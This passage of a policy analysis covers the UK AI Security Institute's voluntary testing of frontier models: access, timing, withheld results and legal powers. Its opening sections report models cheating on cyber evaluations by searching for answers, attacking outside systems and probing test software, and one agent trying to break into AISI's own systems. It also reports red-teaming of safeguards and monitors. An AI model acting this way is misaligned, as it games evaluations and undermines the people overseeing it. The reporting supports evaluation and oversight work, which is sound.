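In the 2024 reports, AISI discussed unread transcripts mainly as a source of false failures. Its later work gives reason to worry about false successes too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used a language model to search transcripts of its cyber tests for cheating, and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat.

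According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of its attempts, the lowest rate of the five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% (67 of 475), the highest. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

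An attempt to cheat does not necessarily raise a score. AISI staff review transcripts before publishing results, and to their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in any result they have published. That review is hard to replace with something less laborious. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

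The 2024 reports contain no sign that Sonnet or o1 cheated, though nobody had read all the transcripts. The main risk of a faulty task in 2024 was that it would make a model look weak, but faulty tasks can now have worse effects. In one 2026 test, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The agent tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI wrote that it could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

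## Outside criticism of voluntary government testing

Outside critics have written little about AISI's October 2024 post or the two joint reports. Most of their criticism is about the arrangement behind these documents, in which companies choose whether to let a government test their models. The two most specific complaints about access date from May and June 2024, before the documents were published.

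The main early study of voluntary government testing was *Under the radar?*, published in July 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body on data and AI. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups. The report concludes that tests alone can't determine whether a model is safe in real use, which is consistent with AISI's refusal to certify models. It says governments would also need other measures, such as incident reports and monitoring after release.

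Interviews like these are good evidence of how the arrangement works in practice, because people who run tests know whether they got the access they asked for. Some of those interviewed said that results do not always change what a company does or whether it releases a model. Sixteen interviews can't show how often that happens or whether AISI's scores were accurate. Checking the scores would require running the tasks again and reading the transcripts.

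### Access to the models

On 17 May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reported that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. This claim came from press reports, not the interviews. When developers did grant access, testers could usually only send prompts through the interface that customers' software uses, and could not see the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that this makes it hard to judge whether a model might have unexpected dangerous abilities.

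By November, UK AISI could reply in *Our First Year* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it to test their most advanced models. The joint reports are stronger evidence because they document two cases in which a developer provided a model before release, but they don't show how often developers refused.

The June complaint was about the depth of AISI's access. When Anthropic released the older Sonnet that month, it said AISI had tested a near-final version. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access". Stein-Perlman reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic's model card also described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had said its outside testers could turn safety filters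 down or off.

Stein-Perlman inferred AISI's access from what Anthropic had left out, which is weak evidence. Stein-Perlman also warned that users may later find dangerous abilities that testers missed. That concern holds whatever access AISI had, and the institutes gave a similar warning about their joint tests.

The joint reports disclose somewhat deeper access to the next two models. US AISI used a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet as a grader, so Anthropic must have supplied one. But AISI had wanted helpful-only models mainly to find out the most a model can do, and grading answers doesn't serve that purpose. The institutes tested o1 without its full safeguards, which suited a capability test but could not show how well the finished product would resist misuse.

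In 2025, AISI got much more of what it had asked for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published that September, describe the companies' work with the British and American institutes. The table compares these accounts with AISI's requests of October 2024.

| AISI's request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
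|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Provided | Provided |
| Ability to switch safeguards off | Provided for some safeguards | Provided versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Regular technical discussions | About once a week | Daily contact at critical times |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guarantee not to log tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some of the access went beyond these requests. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor its products for misuse, and Anthropic gave testers live scores from the classifiers that screen for harmful requests and answers. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it the in-depth access the work required.

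These accounts answer much of the 2024 complaint for two companies, at least for safeguard tests. They are less informative about capability tests, where fine-tuning and keeping the questions secret matter more.

### Time before release

A short test can be enough for a warning, since a weakness that testers find on their second day is still real. But the developer also needs time to fix the problem, and the testers need time to check the fix.

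The work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse shows how long this can take. According to OpenAI, AISI began attacking prototypes in May 2025. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, AISI attacked them again, and the cycle continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A one- or two-week test would have allowed perhaps one round of attacks and fixes.

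Both companies concluded that ongoing work finds more than a single test before release. Neither ran a controlled comparison, and both had an interest in presenting the partnership well. Their conclusion is still plausible, because testers who know a system can design attacks for its particular weaknesses.

A disadvantage of starting earlier is that the model may still change. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that AISI was open to a "bait-and-switch", where it tests one version and the public gets another with different safety features. This could happen without intent to deceive. The o1 test, which used a faulty early version of the model, had a milder form of this problem.

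AISI can avoid this mismatch by testing the released model. The results come too late to influence that release, but they can still give warning of what other models will soon be able to do. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back. Testing a closed model soon after release could therefore give defenders some months to prepare before similar abilities become available to everyone. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so this warning time is getting shorter.

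### Withheld results

AISI withheld its biology findings from both joint reports. OpenAI's system card for o1, the company's own account of the model's safety, also left out the institutes' results. The public therefore did not see the governments' findings until the joint report came out, 13 days after the model's release, and the biology results in that report came only from the American institute.

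There are good security reasons to withhold some of this information. UK AISI wrote in its October post that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about particular ways to cause harm and the people who might try. Such people could use a detailed breakdown of results to work out which model to use for which step.

Even the Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Under the radar?*, suggested that governments keep the details of some tests confidential, because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions or choose the tests on which they do well. This supports hiding questions more than hiding scores. An overall score next to an expert's score reveals little, and US AISI published such comparisons for both models. But those comparisons used a public question set. AISI's private tests may have been closer to real weapons work, which would make their results more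 useful but also riskier to publish.

Withholding results makes outside checking much harder. Other researchers can put the same public questions to a model and compare their scores with US AISI's, but they can't find out whether the results of AISI's biology tests were consistent with those scores or gave cause for alarm.

Readers then have to rely on second-hand accounts, which can be wrong. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, published by CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, states that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. OpenAI's own account, however, describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports, covering ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5, and says that "some" led to each of several kinds of fix. It also notes that AISI had tools and conditions that a real attacker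 would lack. By the end of the most intensive period of testing, AISI could still find attacks that worked against the whole system, though they took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

AISI has since published its Frontier AI Trends Report (December 2025), which covers two years of tests, including chemistry and biology. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency as one reason for publishing it. Trends across many models are useful for policy, but they don't let anyone check the result for a particular model.

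In 2026, AISI published separate cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. In its biology posts that October, it instead examined whether filtering training data makes open-weight protein models safer and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. So the division from 2024 remains to some extent, as AISI publishes cyber results for named models but is more guarded about biology.

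### Power over access and release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's most basic objection in 2024 was that AISI could not compel access or stop a release. It contrasted this with medicines regulation, where companies have some influence on the standards but the regulator decides whether a drug can be sold. In *Safety first?*, it called for powers to obtain models, training data and documents, and to block products that appear too unsafe. Britain could make access a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. The institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry might have to pay part of this.

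The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar case two years later. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when someone identifies harm. It praised AISI's technical ability but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action, so identifying a risk does not necessarily lead to anyone preventing it.

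In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The last point is the hardest for defenders of the voluntary system to answer. Legal power matters most when a company disagrees with AISI's finding, because a company that agrees has its own reasons to act.

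The best argument for voluntary testing is that companies have acted on the findings. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it reports them to the companies to fix. After AISI and CAISI found one way past Anthropic's safeguards, the company redesigned the system to deal with the whole class of attack. AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger during their work together. By July 2026 AISI was also attacking the monitors that companies use internally.

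A law might not have secured this level of cooperation. Parliament can order a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers build special test versions and meet AISI every week to discuss what went wrong. A law could still set a minimum for companies that refuse to cooperate, while others continue to offer more voluntarily.

A power to block releases would also require someone to decide which test results justify using it. In *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked exploring risks as the most workable use of testing at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, with mandatory testing before release last. The 2024 joint tests support that order, because whether a model exceeded a legal limit on its apprentice cyber task score could have depended on a single task. The committee lists the lack of defined risk thresholds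 as the first of its ten gaps. The case for a right of access is therefore stronger than the case for an automatic ban based on a score, since AISI needs access to models to improve the tests.

The government's position changed during 2026. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

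In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan said that early laws against child labour in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors in 1833. This is a fair argument for building up expertise such as AISI's. But the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no equivalent right with AI companies.

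The same day, Narayan said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government had been working with companies and the United States to maintain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. By then, AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan told companies in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

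A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

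Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same amendment much more broadly. In Smith's account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and punish those that refuse. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and that Britain depends too heavily on foreign models to risk delaying them. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Releases therefore already differ between countries, but these figures don't measure how much a testing law would add to the delays and withheld releases.

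Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be an indirect way to get pre-release tests. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier when, for example, an energy company uses its model, but by then the model would usually be on the market. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.
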